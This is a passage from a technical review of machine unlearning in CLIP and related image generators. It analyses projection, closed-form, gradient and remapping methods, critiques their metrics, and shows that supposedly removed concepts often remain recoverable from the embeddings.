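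Prompt erasure also leaves the image embeddings unchanged, so a new prompt such as "a photo of a woman in her twenties" would probably match images of the forgotten group again. Haruna and colleagues still recommend prompt erasure over prompt reweighting where the law requires complete forgetting.

Even if most young women became "old women", this would not show that the unlearning had gone wrong. A model retrained without a class also has to assign that class's images to one of the remaining classes. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, trained models on CIFAR-10 without automobiles, and these models mostly labelled automobiles as trucks. A simple classifier using only the retrained models' truck scores accepted 90.1% of automobiles as trucks. After unlearning with SalUn, a widely used method, the figure was 6.5%, which the researchers count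 as evidence that the model still treats automobiles differently from a model that never learned them. A shift to the nearest remaining class is therefore expected if retraining is the standard, although calling a young woman old may do more harm than calling a car a truck.

### Metrics that penalise improvement

The redistribution score counts gains and losses in accuracy alike. Prompt reweighting has the worst score, 37.62, because it raised accuracy by 69.99 points for older women and 28.75 for older men, and lowered it by 14.11 for young men. The projection has the best score, 21.47. It lowered accuracy by 29.86 points for young men and 34.45 for older men, and raised it by 0.10 for older women. A method that forgot young women completely and labelled everyone else correctly would score 45.46, worse than all three methods.

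The parity gap has the same defect. Once forget accuracy is zero, the gap equals the highest accuracy among the retained groups. Perfect forgetting with perfect retained accuracy would therefore give a gap of 1, the worst possible value.

Haruna and colleagues describe a fundamental trade-off between forgetting and fairness, but even an ideal method would show a trade-off on these two metrics. The methods rank differently when only losses are counted. The average loss across the retained groups is zero for prompt erasure, 4.7 points for prompt reweighting and 21.4 points for the projection.

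### Nearly parallel averages do not prevent erasure

Haruna and colleagues support their impossibility claim by citing *LEACE* as requiring the forgotten and retained averages to be orthogonal. *LEACE* instead requires the averages to be equal, and its appendix notes that projecting out the difference between them achieves this.

The projection in this experiment makes $\mu_f$ and $\mu_r$ equal before any rescaling, whatever the cosine between them. A cosine of 0.929 is unsurprising in CLIP because all its image embeddings share a large common vector.

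The 64.3% accuracy that remained on young women may therefore be a poor measure of how much information survived. Equal averages mean that the "young woman" prompt's average lead over any other prompt is the same for young women as for everyone else. If that lead is positive, the model may label many people in every group "young woman". Forget accuracy would then stay high even if the label had become nearly meaningless, and retained accuracy would fall, as it did, from 54.54% to 33.14%. This argument holds even if the image embeddings are rescaled, because rescaling doesn't change which prompt an image matches best.

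The reconstructed accuracies show that this explanation can hold only in part. If every mislabelled photograph in the retained groups had received the label "young woman", the label would cover about 60% of those groups, compared with 64% of the young women. It would then barely distinguish young women from the rest as a whole. But the model labelled 62.6% of young men correctly, so at most 37.4% of them can have received the label, and it still helped to tell young women from young men. The projection allows this because it makes the young women's average equal to that of the other three groups combined, not to each group's average.

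Men accounted for almost all of the losses. About 80% of the retained photographs show men, so the difference between $\mu_f$ and $\mu_r$ probably mostly reflects gender. If so, the method removed much of the gender information and had less effect on what distinguishes young women from older women.

The paper doesn't include a confusion matrix, which would show how often each group received each label after the projection, including how many men the model labeled as young women. It also doesn't include a new probe trained on the projected embeddings to distinguish young women from everyone else. Testing such a probe on new people would help show whether the information had survived.

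### Why a stronger projection undoes itself

Haruna and colleagues also varied the strength $s$ of the projection from 0 to 3, replacing each image embedding $x$ with

$$x_s=x-s\,(x\cdot v)\,v$$

Forgetting was greatest at $s=1$. Higher values of $s$ partly restored the original behaviour. The paper attributes this to over-projection and treats it as consistent with its impossibility claim.

The paper does not derive this result, but a short calculation explains it, assuming that the prompts underwent the same change as the images at every strength. Let $x_\perp$ and $w_\perp$ be the parts of an image embedding and a prompt embedding at right angles to $v$. Their similarity before rescaling is then

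$$x_s\cdot w_s=x_\perp\cdot w_\perp+(1-s)^2\,(x\cdot v)(w\cdot v)$$

Suppose an image has a component of 0.3 along $v$ and a prompt has 0.2, so together they contribute 0.06 to the similarity. At $s=1$ both components are zero. At $s=1.5$ they are −0.15 and −0.1, which contribute 0.015. At $s=2$ they are −0.3 and −0.2, and the contribution is 0.06 again because the minus signs cancel. At $s=3$ the contribution is 0.24, four times the original.

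Rescaling does not change the pattern, because the squared lengths also depend on $s$ only through $(1-s)^2$. Strengths of 0.5 and 1.5 must therefore produce identical labels. A strength of 2 must produce the same labels as the original model, because it reflects all the image and prompt embeddings and so leaves every angle between them unchanged.

The same thing would happen in any embedding space and for any direction $v$, even a random one, so the result is not evidence about CLIP's geometry. If only the image embeddings had changed, the factor would be $1-s$, and a strength of 2 would reverse the component's effect instead of restoring it.

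### Gender and age compared

The ordering of the cosines does not depend on any of these problems. Groups of the same gender but different ages are 19 to 21 degrees apart, while groups of the same age but different genders are 28 to 29 degrees apart. The original model's errors fit this ordering, since it classified most older women as young but rarely classified young men as women. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* adds evidence from another task, finding statistically significant gender disparities in ViT-L/14's occupation predictions for 19 of 42 occupations and age disparities for only 7.

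The ordering may be specific to CelebA's division of celebrities into young and not young. Unreliable age labels would put some young faces in the older groups and some older faces in the young ones, bringing the two age groups' averages closer together.

Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) found a different pattern over a wider range of ages. In *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI*, they used ViT-B/32 to compute the average cosine between individual FairFace photographs within each group. It was 0.566 for men and 0.592 for women, but 0.692 for children under three and 0.623 for people over 70. Two faces of the same gender were therefore less similar, on average, than two very young faces or two very old ones. These cosines are much lower than those between Haruna and colleagues' group averages because averaging cancels most of the differences between individuals.

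The experiment also supports Haruna and colleagues' advice to report accuracy for every group. Prompt reweighting had the highest retained accuracy, 82.75%, but this average does not show the 14-point loss for young men. *Group-Robust Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes a related problem. When the data to be forgotten come mostly from one group, unlearning can reduce the model's performance on the members of that group it was supposed to keep recognising.

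## Unlearning classes and people by changing the model

The edits that Haruna and colleagues tested act on embeddings CLIP has already computed, so anyone who runs the original model can skip them. Other methods change the model's weights, so a company could release the altered model in place of the original. These methods can make CLIP stop naming dog breeds, women or a particular celebrity, often with little damage to other labels. Few of their tests check whether the image embeddings still carry information about the removed class or person.

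### A matrix computed from class names

CLIP's image encoder ends by multiplying the image's features by a matrix, and a researcher can merge a second matrix into that one. Mishra, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing CLIP Memories*, calculate such a second matrix, $W$, from the names of the classes alone. It should shrink the text embeddings of the forget classes, hold those of the retained classes in place, and otherwise change as little as possible. If the columns of $T_f$ are the text embeddings of the forget classes and the columns of $T_r$ are those of the retained classes, $W$ minimises

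$$\|W-I\|^2+\lambda\|WT_f\|^2+\mu\|WT_r-T_r\|^2$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged, and each squared norm is a sum of squared entries. The user sets $\lambda$, the strength of forgetting, and $\mu$, the strength of retention.

The expression has a single minimum, where its derivative with respect to $W$ is zero:

$$(W-I)+\lambda WT_fT_f^{\top}+\mu(WT_r-T_r)T_r^{\top}=0$$

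Collecting the terms that contain $W$ gives the solution:

$$W=(I+\mu T_rT_r^{\top})(I+\lambda T_fT_f^{\top}+\mu T_rT_r^{\top})^{-1}$$

In a two-dimensional example, let the forget class lie at (1, 0) and the retained class at (0.6, 0.8), with $\lambda=100$ and $\mu=1$. Then

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1/83&24/83\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The forget class moves to about (0.01, 0). The retained class moves to about (0.24, 0.8), which has a cosine similarity of 0.94 with its old position. Deleting the forget direction outright would move the retained class to (0, 0.8) and lower that similarity to 0.8.

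Mishra and colleagues used the method to make CLIP forget 40% of the classes in each of four datasets. The table gives the accuracy of ViT-B/32 in per cent.

| | Forget classes, before | Forget classes, after | Retained classes, before | Retained classes, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cars | 82.23 | 0.38 | 81.45 | 75.42 |
| Stanford Dogs | 80.38 | 0.00 | 60.18 | 50.30 |
| Caltech101 (varied objects) | 83.76 | 0.00 | 95.13 | 94.44 |
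| Oxford Flowers | 71.80 | 0.00 | 70.50 | 69.10 |

Forgetting was almost complete on every dataset, but the loss of accuracy on the retained classes varied. Accuracy fell by less than one point on the varied objects in Caltech101 and by nearly ten on the dog breeds. On a dataset of bird species, it fell by a third, from 38.50% to 25.60%. Overlap between the text embeddings of similar classes probably explains most of this variation, although accuracy fell little on the flowers. The number of forgotten classes also matters. When Mishra and colleagues removed only three dog breeds, accuracy on the other breeds went from 68.4% to 68.1%.

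Two of the paper's tables give different forget accuracies for Stanford Dogs at the same setting ($\lambda=100$, $\mu=1$), 4.8% and 7.6%, even though the calculation is deterministic.

Mishra and colleagues also report an "MIA" score. MIA usually stands for membership inference attack, an attempt to work out whether particular records were in a model's training data. Their score is only the drop in forget accuracy minus the drop in retained accuracy. For Stanford Dogs it is $80.38-9.88=70.50$. It adds no information to the two accuracies and doesn't measure whether an attacker could detect training data. They also describe a low score as better in one passage and a high score as better in another, but under their formula a high score is better.

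### Why the matrix destroys no information

For any finite $\lambda$ and $\mu$, $W$ has an inverse. Take the first factor in the solution and any vector $x$ other than zero:

$$x^{\top}(I+\mu T_rT_r^{\top})x=\|x\|^2+\mu\|T_r^{\top}x\|^2>0$$

The factor therefore never sends a nonzero vector to zero, which makes it invertible. The same argument works for the matrix inside the second factor, so the product $W$ is invertible as well:

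$$W^{-1}=(I+\lambda T_fT_f^{\top}+\mu T_rT_r^{\top})(I+\mu T_rT_r^{\top})^{-1}$$

In the two-dimensional example, the inverse has the rows (83, −24) and (0, 1). It returns both classes to exactly where they started.

Rescaling $Wx$ to length one also loses no information. The original embedding had length one, so multiplying by $W^{-1}$ and rescaling again recovers it. An attacker does not need to know $W$. If a linear classifier with weights $w$ can recognise the forgotten class in the original embeddings, the weights $(W^{-1})^{\top}w$ give the same score on $Wx$, and a new probe can learn them. In practice, strong regularisation or coarse rounding could make a direction that has shrunk 83-fold harder to use.

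The match between an altered image and a prompt $y$ shows what the method does change:

$$(Wx)\cdot y=x\cdot(W^{\top}y)$$

Replacing each prompt embedding $y$ with $W^{\top}y$ and leaving the image embeddings unchanged would produce the same labels. The edit to the model is therefore equivalent to using new prompt embeddings, and the accuracies in the table show only that CLIP no longer labels the classes correctly.

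$W$ becomes a true projection only as $\lambda$ approaches infinity. Even then, it would remove text directions, which Lee and colleagues found can lie at a large angle to the image directions for the same concepts.

### Training images and captions apart

Further training can change far more than a final matrix, because it can alter how both encoders process their inputs. CLIPErase, the method with which Yang and colleagues made CLIP forget apples, minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

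- **Forgetting:** the average dot product between the forget images and their own captions, which training pushes down.
- **Retention:** CLIP's original training loss, computed on the retained image-text pairs.
- **Consistency:** a penalty for differences between the output probabilities of the old and new models on the retained pairs.

On CIFAR-100, CLIPErase lowered accuracy on the forgotten class from 86.08% to 0%. Accuracy on the retained classes rose from 72.85% to 90.99%, probably because the method trains on CIFAR-100 images of those classes. A simpler method that also trains on them, but has no consistency loss, reached 89.96%. Retained accuracy on CIFAR-100 is therefore a poor test of whether CLIP's other abilities survived.

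The figure also depended on which class the model unlearned. In a second set of runs, it was 91% after unlearning apples, but about 78% after unlearning camels, mountains, porcupines or televisions.

The damage to other concepts is easier to see on Flickr30K, a collection of photographs with descriptive sentences. The share of sentences that retrieved the right photograph first fell from 28.61% to 3.37% for the forgotten concept. It also fell for everything else, from 22.76% to 17.71%, a loss of more than a fifth.

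The experiment closest to removing gender used 120,000 image-text pairs from the web, 2,284 of which formed the forget set for "woman". Unlearning reduced zero-shot accuracy on this set from 95.32% to 0.33%, while accuracy on the remaining pairs rose from 93.90% to 94.19%. When Yang and colleagues added "man", "girl", "boy", "person" and similar words, the forget set grew to 42,577 pairs. Accuracy on this larger set fell from 93.14% to 5.75%, and accuracy on the other pairs fell by about 1.4 percentage points.

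These are strong results for naming. But the forget set contained only images whose captions matched certain keywords, so photographs of women with other captions, such as "actress", presumably stayed in the retain set, where training reinforced them.

The forgetting loss also does not require image embeddings to change. If the text encoder replaced the embedding $t$ of every forgotten caption with $-t$, an image-caption similarity of 0.3 would become −0.3, as the loss requires, and every photograph would keep its embedding.

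### One step in one layer

Cai, Tan and Asif (2025), in *Targeted Unlearning with Single Layer Unlearning Gradient*, change a single layer of CLIP in a single step. Their method, SLUG, starts from two gradients for each layer. One, $g_f$, is the direction in which a change to the layer's weights $\theta$ most affects the match between the forget images and their captions. The other, $g_r$, is the corresponding direction for CLIP's training loss on retained pairs. SLUG then scores each layer on two measures:

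$$\text{importance}=\frac{\|g_f\|}{\|\theta\|},\qquad \text{alignment}=\cos(g_f,g_r)$$

A small step of size $s$ along $g_f$ changes the retained loss by about $s\,g_f\cdot g_r$. If the two gradients are orthogonal, this product is zero, so forgetting barely changes the retained loss. This orthogonality is between directions in the model's weights, not directions in the embedding space.

SLUG keeps only the layers that no other layer beats on both measures. For each of these, it searches for the smallest step that brings forget accuracy to zero. It then picks the layer with the lowest forget accuracy, breaking ties in favor of the layer that preserves the most accuracy on other images.

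To test the method on named celebrities, Cai and colleagues collected 1,000 to 6,000 captioned pictures of each person from LAION-400M, plus about 7,900 other pairs to retain. The table shows how accurately CLIP then identified people in CelebA photographs, in per cent. Gradient ascent repeatedly raises the loss on the forget set, and SalUn does the same but changes only the weights that most affect that loss. Results for both are from the slower of two training speeds.

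| | Forgotten person | ImageNet | CelebA celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.05 | 60.12 | 61.38 |
| SLUG | 0.00 | 59.96 | 58.32 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 60.03 | 53.86 |
| SalUn | 3.33 | 60.26 | 55.81 |
| One step in every layer | 0.00 | 59.70 | 53.74 |

The methods hardly differ on ImageNet. SLUG does better at naming other celebrities, who resemble the forgotten person much more than animals and objects do. The choice of layer also matters a great deal when only one is changed. Changing a random layer lowered ImageNet accuracy to 33.38%, and changing the layer with the highest importance, chosen without regard to alignment, lowered it to 21.04%.

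SLUG also removed seven ImageNet classes, one at a time, and accuracy on the other classes fell by at most about two percentage points. For three of the removed classes, Cai and colleagues also measured accuracy on closely related classes. After SLUG removed the revolver class, accuracy on related classes was 43.59%, but without the original model's accuracy on those classes, this could be a large loss or none.

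SLUG can choose a layer in either encoder. To make CLIP forget Elon Musk, it changed the image encoder in ViT-B/16 but the text encoder in EVA01-g-14, a much larger model. Changing the text encoder left the embedding of every photograph of Musk unchanged, so a face verifier that compares these embeddings would match two photographs of him as well as before. Cai and colleagues accept that they cannot claim complete erasure.

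### Mapping names and faces to a neutral point

*Defending Our Privacy With Backdoors* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier method that gives each forgotten person a specific new position. It borrows the idea from backdoor attacks, which give a model a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Here the trigger is a person's name or face.

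The method trains the text encoder to give a sentence containing the person's name the same embedding as that sentence with "human" in its place. It trains the image encoder to map photographs of the person to the average embedding of many celebrities' faces. A second term in the loss keeps the embeddings of ordinary captions and pictures close to their original values. The method takes a few minutes and needs only the person's name, or about 30 photographs of them.

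Hintersdorf and colleagues remapped the names of people whom their own identity inference test had found in the training data, then repeated the test. After they remapped 64 names at once, the test identified none of these people, and accuracy on a version of ImageNet fell by less than one percentage point.

Faces were harder to unlearn than names. The test identified no one after one or two people were removed, but it succeeded more often as more people were removed. Removing 64 faces lowered ImageNet accuracy by 4.73 points. Hintersdorf and colleagues suggest two causes. Photographs vary in angle, lighting and age, while a name is always spelled the same way. Face embeddings also lie closer together than name embeddings, so it is hard to move some without disturbing the others. Remapping both encoders reduced identification to zero for every group size.

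Identity inference relies on names, so it cannot show whether the model still groups a person's photographs. Perfect remapping could make this grouping tighter, because all photographs of one forgotten person would land on the same point and a verifier would match them easily. Zakharov's criterion for forgetting a face requires the opposite. If 64 people shared the point, a verifier could not tell them apart, but it could still recognise that a photograph showed one of the 64.

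### Suppressing one concept within an image

The forget images usually show more than the target concept. Unlearning "dog" by pushing a whole photograph of a dog on a beach away from its caption may also damage the model's representation of beaches. Lin, Lin and colleagues (*ICED*, 2026) try to change only the part of the embedding that belongs to the target.

A multimodal language model first lists the objects, attributes and settings in the forget images. CLIP's text encoder turns these words into embeddings, which become the columns of a dictionary $C$. Lin and colleagues subtract the average image embedding from the images and the average concept embedding from the dictionary, to reduce the modality gap. They then describe each image $z$ as a sum of a few concepts by minimising

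$$\|Cw-z\|^2+\lambda\sum_k w_k,\qquad w_k\ge 0$$

The weight $w_k$ is the strength of concept $k$ in the image, and the penalty $\lambda$ sets most weights to zero. Each dictionary entry is a word, so the concepts already have names, unlike the features of the sparse autoencoders that other researchers have fitted to CLIP.

The image encoder is then trained on three losses. The first separates the rebuilt embedding from the part the concepts do not explain. The second pulls each forget image towards a version rebuilt without the target and its synonyms. The third is CLIP's usual loss on retained images. As written, the first loss uses an embedding rebuilt from all the concepts, so it does not single out the target. The CIFAR-10 result is consistent with this: using the first loss alone to forget airplanes reduced airplane accuracy to 0% but also cut accuracy on the other nine classes from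 66.61% to 40.53%.

Lin and colleagues proved a limit on how selective an ideal deletion can be. Suppose the target concepts have a total weight of 0.5 in an image. If each concept has a similarity of at least 0.8 to the target prompt, deleting them lowers that prompt's score by at least $0.8\times 0.5=0.4$. If each has a similarity of at most 0.1 to another prompt, that prompt's score changes by at most 0.05. If that similarity were 0.6, the change could be as large as 0.3. The theorem describes only the ideal deletion and does not guarantee that a trained encoder will achieve it.

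The table shows results, in per cent, for a ResNet-50 version of CLIP. The retained classes are three related ImageNet classes for the two animals and the other nine CIFAR-10 classes for the two vehicles. ObjectNet, a collection of everyday objects in unusual positions, measures general ability, and the original model scored 25.83% on it.

| Forgotten class | Its accuracy | Retained classes | ObjectNet, after |
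|---|---|---|---|
| Box turtle | 68.00 → 1.20 | 48.67 → 50.68 | 20.91 |
| Red fox | 48.00 → 0.00 | 38.67 → 49.99 | 23.37 |
| Airplane | 54.10 → 1.20 | 66.61 → 74.61 | 24.34 |
| Truck | 84.80 → 1.60 | 63.20 → 70.63 | 23.14 |

The related classes did not lose accuracy. Those related to the red fox gained 11 points, probably because the encoder was trained on them and because the model stopped mislabeling their images as "red fox". The side effects appeared on datasets not used in training. Forgetting box turtles reduced accuracy on ObjectNet by about a fifth and lowered accuracy on pictures of food from 76.49% to 71.66%.

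Another of the general tests, STL-10, shows that the forgetting was incomplete. After a larger CLIP model had been made to forget airplanes, it named 0% of the airplanes in CIFAR-10 correctly but scored 92.85% on STL-10. Airplanes are one of STL-10's ten equally common classes, so a model that got every airplane wrong could score at most 90%. The larger model must therefore have named more than a quarter of STL-10's airplanes correctly. The forgetting seems to have depended partly on the style of CIFAR-10's tiny, blurred pictures.

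### Images that stay separable

Unlike the studies above, *Machine Unlearning in Hyperbolic vs. Euclidean Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Pujol Vidal, Nasrollahi and colleagues, 2025) trained a new classifier on the altered image embeddings. It used alignment calibration, a method much like CLIPErase, to make a small CLIP model trained on captioned pictures from Reddit forget dogs. Alignment calibration lowers the similarity between dog pictures and their own captions, raises their similarity to the captions of other dog pictures, and trains on retained pairs as usual.

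Zero-shot accuracy on the dogs in CIFAR-10 fell from 66.4% to 21.2%, while accuracy on the other classes fell only slightly, from 59.4% to 58.7%. Continued training on the retained pairs alone left dog accuracy at 63.6%, so the forgetting losses caused most of the drop. Yet a linear probe on the altered image embeddings correctly classified 85.2% of the dogs, compared with 89.9% of the other classes.

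The contrast was sharper in MERU, a similar model that places its embeddings in hyperbolic space, a curved geometry suited to hierarchies. Its zero-shot accuracy on dogs fell from 94.6% to 0%, yet the probe still recognised 85.5% of them. Pujol Vidal and colleagues ran each experiment only once, but chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

*Machine Unlearning in Hyperbolic vs. Euclidean Multimodal Contrastive Learning* reports no probe accuracies from before the unlearning, but a fair comparison is still possible because it includes runs that forgot different sets of concepts. The table gives the probe's percentage accuracy on food and flowers in the CLIP model.

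| Concepts forgotten | Food | Flowers |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 84.5 | 95.4 |
| Dogs and cats | 84.6 | 95.7 |
| Dogs, cats, food and plants | 84.3 | 95.4 |

Forgetting food and plants made almost no difference to how well a probe could recognise them.

Pujol Vidal and colleagues attribute this to the method's forgetting losses, which depend only on similarities between images and captions. Training can minimize these losses by breaking the link between images and captions, and nothing in them rewards mixing dog pictures with the others. The retained classes are a second reason, because the features that distinguish cats from horses also distinguish dogs.

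Work on ordinary image classifiers supports the second explanation. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) reports that features of the forgotten class still clustered around their average after unlearning, and that a probe could recognise the class even in a model trained only on the retained classes. Unlearning first suppressed the output layer and left the features largely intact. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) lists probe accuracy for every forgotten class, separately from how well an attacker can restore the class using only the released model.

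A few methods target the features directly. *POUR* (2025) relies on neural collapse, a pattern in which the average features of a classifier's classes end up equally far apart, so each class has its own direction. CLIP's overlapping concepts do not fit this pattern well.

In *Forgotten but Recognizable*, Cai and colleagues propose another such method, ERASE, which moves the features of each forgotten class onto those of the retained classes:

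$$x\mapsto m_r+A(x-m_f)$$

Here $m_f$ and $m_r$ are the average features of a forgotten and a retained class, and the matrix $A$ gives the forgotten class the same spread as the retained one. Matching both the average and the spread is more than linear guardedness requires. ERASE predicts the averages and spreads of the retained classes from the model, so it needs no images of them. In tests on classification, segmentation and object detection, new classifiers rarely recognised the forgotten classes.

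None of the CLIP experiments compared the altered model with one trained from scratch without the concept, so they did not test whether the altered model behaves as if it had never learned the concept.

| Method | What it changes | Data it needs | Aim of removal that its tests address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-form matrix | Final matrix of the image encoder | Names of the forget and retained classes | Naming |
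| CLIPErase | Both encoders | Captioned images to forget and to retain | Naming |
| SLUG | One layer of either encoder | 1,000 to 6,000 captioned pictures per person, and about 7,900 others | Naming |
| Neutral remapping | Text encoder, image encoder or both | A name or about 30 photographs per person, and ordinary captions or pictures | Naming |
| ICED | Image encoder | Images to forget and to retain, and a multimodal language model | Naming |
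| Alignment calibration | Both encoders | Captioned images to forget and to retain | Naming, and information in the embedding (which remained) |
| ERASE | Features of the forgotten classes | No images of the retained classes | Information in the embedding |

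## Overlapping concepts: evidence from image generators and visual chatbots

Tests of unlearning in CLIP mostly checked labels, and few looked closely at the concepts most similar to the removed one. Researchers have studied this problem in more detail in larger systems that contain CLIP-type encoders. The image generator Stable Diffusion receives its prompts through CLIP's text encoder, and LLaVA, a chatbot that answers questions about pictures, receives the pictures through CLIP's image encoder. Stable Diffusion takes one vector for each word or part of a word, and LLaVA takes one for each patch of the picture, instead of the single embedding that CLIP compares by cosine similarity. Both then process these vectors in many further layers. Results about the encoder's own output therefore apply fairly directly to CLIP, but results about the later layers apply only by analogy, because those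 layers may mix concepts that CLIP separates or separate concepts that CLIP mixes.

### Concept regions in an image generator

Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, argue that no method can thoroughly remove a concept from a generator without disturbing the concepts that overlap with it. Stable Diffusion turns random noise into a picture in a series of steps. Halfway through these steps, the researchers recorded the output of one layer in which the prompt influences the picture, and averaged it over the picture to get a single vector, the prompt's activation. A concept's region is the set of activations from all prompts whose pictures show the concept.

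To measure overlap, they extend each region by a distance $\rho$ in every direction. If $R_u$ is the extended region of the target concept and $R_c$ that of another concept $c$, the entanglement coefficient is the share of the target's volume that other concepts also cover:

$$\kappa=\frac{\mathrm{vol}\left(R_u\cap\bigcup_{c\neq u}R_c\right)}{\mathrm{vol}(R_u)}$$

Nobody can compute such volumes in hundreds of dimensions, so Wang and colleagues estimated $\kappa$ from samples. They put each concept's name into the same 50 sentence templates. For "horse", the estimate is the share of the 50 horse activations that lie within $\rho$ of an activation for a neighbouring concept, such as "mare" or "donkey". They measured distance by cosine and set $\rho$ to the median distance between two horse activations. The estimate was 0.81 for horses, 0.89 for dogs and 0.27 for castles. The "mare" activations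 covered 78% of the horse activations. Adding "pony" raised this to 81%, and adding five more neighbours did not change it.

All the concepts appear in the same 50 template sentences, so $\kappa$ can be high simply because changing the animal moves the activation less than changing the scene does. A high $\kappa$ therefore doesn't rule out a classifier that tells horses from mares perfectly.

### The lower bound and its proof

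The bound uses three more quantities:

- $\varepsilon$ is the highest probability, over all prompts, that the altered model still draws the target.
- $\gamma$ is the limit on how far the alteration may move the activations of prompts for other concepts, on average.
- $L$ is the most that the probability of drawing a concept can change per unit of distance between activations.

The theorem states that

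$$\gamma\ge\frac{\kappa(1-\varepsilon)}{L}$$

The proof begins with a prompt that originally produced a horse. The probability of a horse must fall from 1 to at most $\varepsilon$, and it can fall by at most $L$ per unit of distance the activation moves, so the activation must move at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$. The proof then assumes that a share $\kappa$ of the prompts for other concepts have activations in the overlap, and that these activations must move at least as far. Multiplying the share by the distance gives the bound.

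For horses, $\kappa=0.81$ and $L$ is estimated at $0.174$. If a horse may still appear with 5% probability, each horse activation must move by at least $0.95/0.174\approx 5.46$, and activations for other concepts must move by at least $0.81\times 5.46\approx 4.4$ on average. With the value for castles, $\kappa=0.27$, the minimum average for other concepts would be about 1.5.

### Where the proof needs more than overlap

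Removing a concept need not move others just because they are nearby. Suppose the first of two coordinates represents the scene and the second the animal. Horses have a second coordinate of 0.1 and donkeys −0.1, and both are spread evenly from 0 to 10 along the first. With $\rho=1$, the extended regions overlap by about 90%. The probability of a horse drops from 1 to 0 over a distance of 0.2, so $L=5$. According to the theorem, removing horses completely must move donkeys by at least $0.9/5=0.18$ on average. But setting every second coordinate to −0.1 turns all the horses into donkeys without moving the donkeys.

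The proof excludes this case by applying the minimum movement to every activation within $\rho$ of the target's region, "by continuity of the displacement field". Continuity does not justify this step, because the movement in the example shrinks smoothly from 0.2 at the horses to zero at the donkeys. The theorem therefore holds only for alterations that cannot move nearby activations differently. The conflict is unavoidable where one activation belongs to both concepts, as it would for a prompt that produces a horse beside a donkey.

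A second weak point is the share of other prompts in the overlap, because the theorem averages over all other concepts and most of them are unlike horses. Wang and colleagues used a vocabulary of 65 concepts, in which horses had seven neighbours. If only those seven overlapped with horses, at most 7 in 64 of the other prompts, or 11%, could lie in the overlap. The minimum average movement would then fall from 4.4 to about 0.6.

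The bound also concerns how far an activation moves. $L$ limits how much that movement can change the output, but even a large movement can have no visible effect on the pictures.

Wang and colleagues tested some of their assumptions. To estimate $L$, they compared hundreds of pairs of prompts that differed by a synonym, a scene, a related concept or an unrelated one. No pair exceeded their estimate of 0.174, but they chose that value to fit these pairs. The pairs also came from the original model, whereas the proof compares the original model with the altered one. They also measured how far activations moved under six methods for removing horses. Horse activations moved by about 6 to 16 units, consistent with the minimum of 5.5. One method, TRUST, moved horse activations by 15.8 units, those for ponies, donkeys and deer by 8.8, and those for castles and cars by 3.1. Closely related concepts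 moved more, although the proof does not establish that they must.

### Thirteen methods compared

The broadest evidence for the conflict comes from tests of 13 removal methods on dogs, bears, horses, cats and castles. CLIP ViT-B/32 labeled each picture with one of the 65 concept names. The table shows four of the methods. "Removed" is the percentage of pictures generated from prompts naming the target that CLIP labeled as something else. The other columns give accuracy on other concepts as a percentage of the original model's accuracy.

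| | Removed | Neighbours kept | Unrelated concepts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 80.6 | 88.6 | 99.3 |
| TRUST | 94.2 | 76.4 | 98.0 |
| CPE | 99.6 | 71.9 | 99.6 |
| STEREO | 99.8 | 18.0 | 70.8 |

No method averaged more than 90% removal while keeping more than 80% of its accuracy on neighbouring concepts. A method can also appear to succeed because the test prompts name the target. After removal with SEOT, a method that adjusts the prompt's embedding, 24.5% of prompts that mentioned only related things, such as jockeys and racetracks for horses, still produced the target.

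It is less certain whether the damage grows with $\kappa$. With STEREO, accuracy on neighbours fell steadily, from 32.0% of its original value for castles to 1.8% for dogs. But SEOT removed castles in 98.0% of pictures and kept 98.2% of the accuracy on neighbours, so the damage also depended heavily on the method. When Wang and colleagues tested four methods on five more targets, average accuracy on neighbours fell from 65.0% for snakes ($\kappa=0.37$) to 58.8% for cars ($\kappa=0.83$), a small difference in the predicted direction.

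They also estimated $\kappa$ in the CLIP text embeddings used by SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion, and found a value of 1 for nine of ten concepts. In T5, a text encoder trained without images, $\kappa$ was 0 for all five concepts tested. The CLIP result is compatible with the nearly right angles that Uselis and colleagues found in CLIP's image embeddings, because those angles were between the directions of different attributes, such as shape and position, whereas $\kappa$ measures how close the whole embeddings of similar concepts, such as horses and ponies, are to one another. None of these experiments removed a person's identity.

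### Protecting a list of concepts exactly

If nearby concepts differ along some direction, an edit can in principle use that direction alone. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, start from a widely used method that does not do this. UCE (Unified Concept Editing) changes a matrix $W_0$ through which the generator processes its prompt. It replaces the target's embedding $c$ with a harmless substitute $c^*$, such as "box" for "cassette player", while trying to preserve a list of other embeddings $p_j$. The new matrix $W$ minimises

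$$\|Wc-W_0c^*\|^2+\sum_j\|Wp_j-W_0p_j\|^2$$

This is a least-squares compromise, like the matrix that Mishra and colleagues computed for CLIP from class names. Its solution is

$$W-W_0=W_0(c^*-c)\,c^\top N^{-1},\qquad N=cc^\top+\sum_j p_jp_j^\top$$

The change moves the output for any preserved embedding $p$ in the same direction as the output for the target (or the exact opposite). The ratio of the two movements is

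$$\frac{|c^\top N^{-1}p|}{|c^\top N^{-1}c|}$$

so a preserved concept suffers more when it correlates strongly with the target, as weighted by $N^{-1}$.

The explanation applies less widely than it seems to. If the target's embedding is not a linear combination of the preserved ones, least squares can satisfy every term exactly, and no preserved concept moves. Any interference then comes from the penalty that implementations often add to discourage large changes. For example, suppose the target lies at (1, 0), a preserved concept lies at (0.6, 0.8), and the penalty weight is 0.5. The edit then moves the target's output by only 60% of the intended change, and it moves the preserved concept's output by 16% of the intended change.

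Double projection requires the preserved outputs not to change at all. If $c_\perp$ is the part of the target's embedding at right angles to every preserved embedding, the change becomes

$$W-W_0=\frac{W_0(c^*-c)\,c_\perp^\top}{\|c_\perp\|^2}$$

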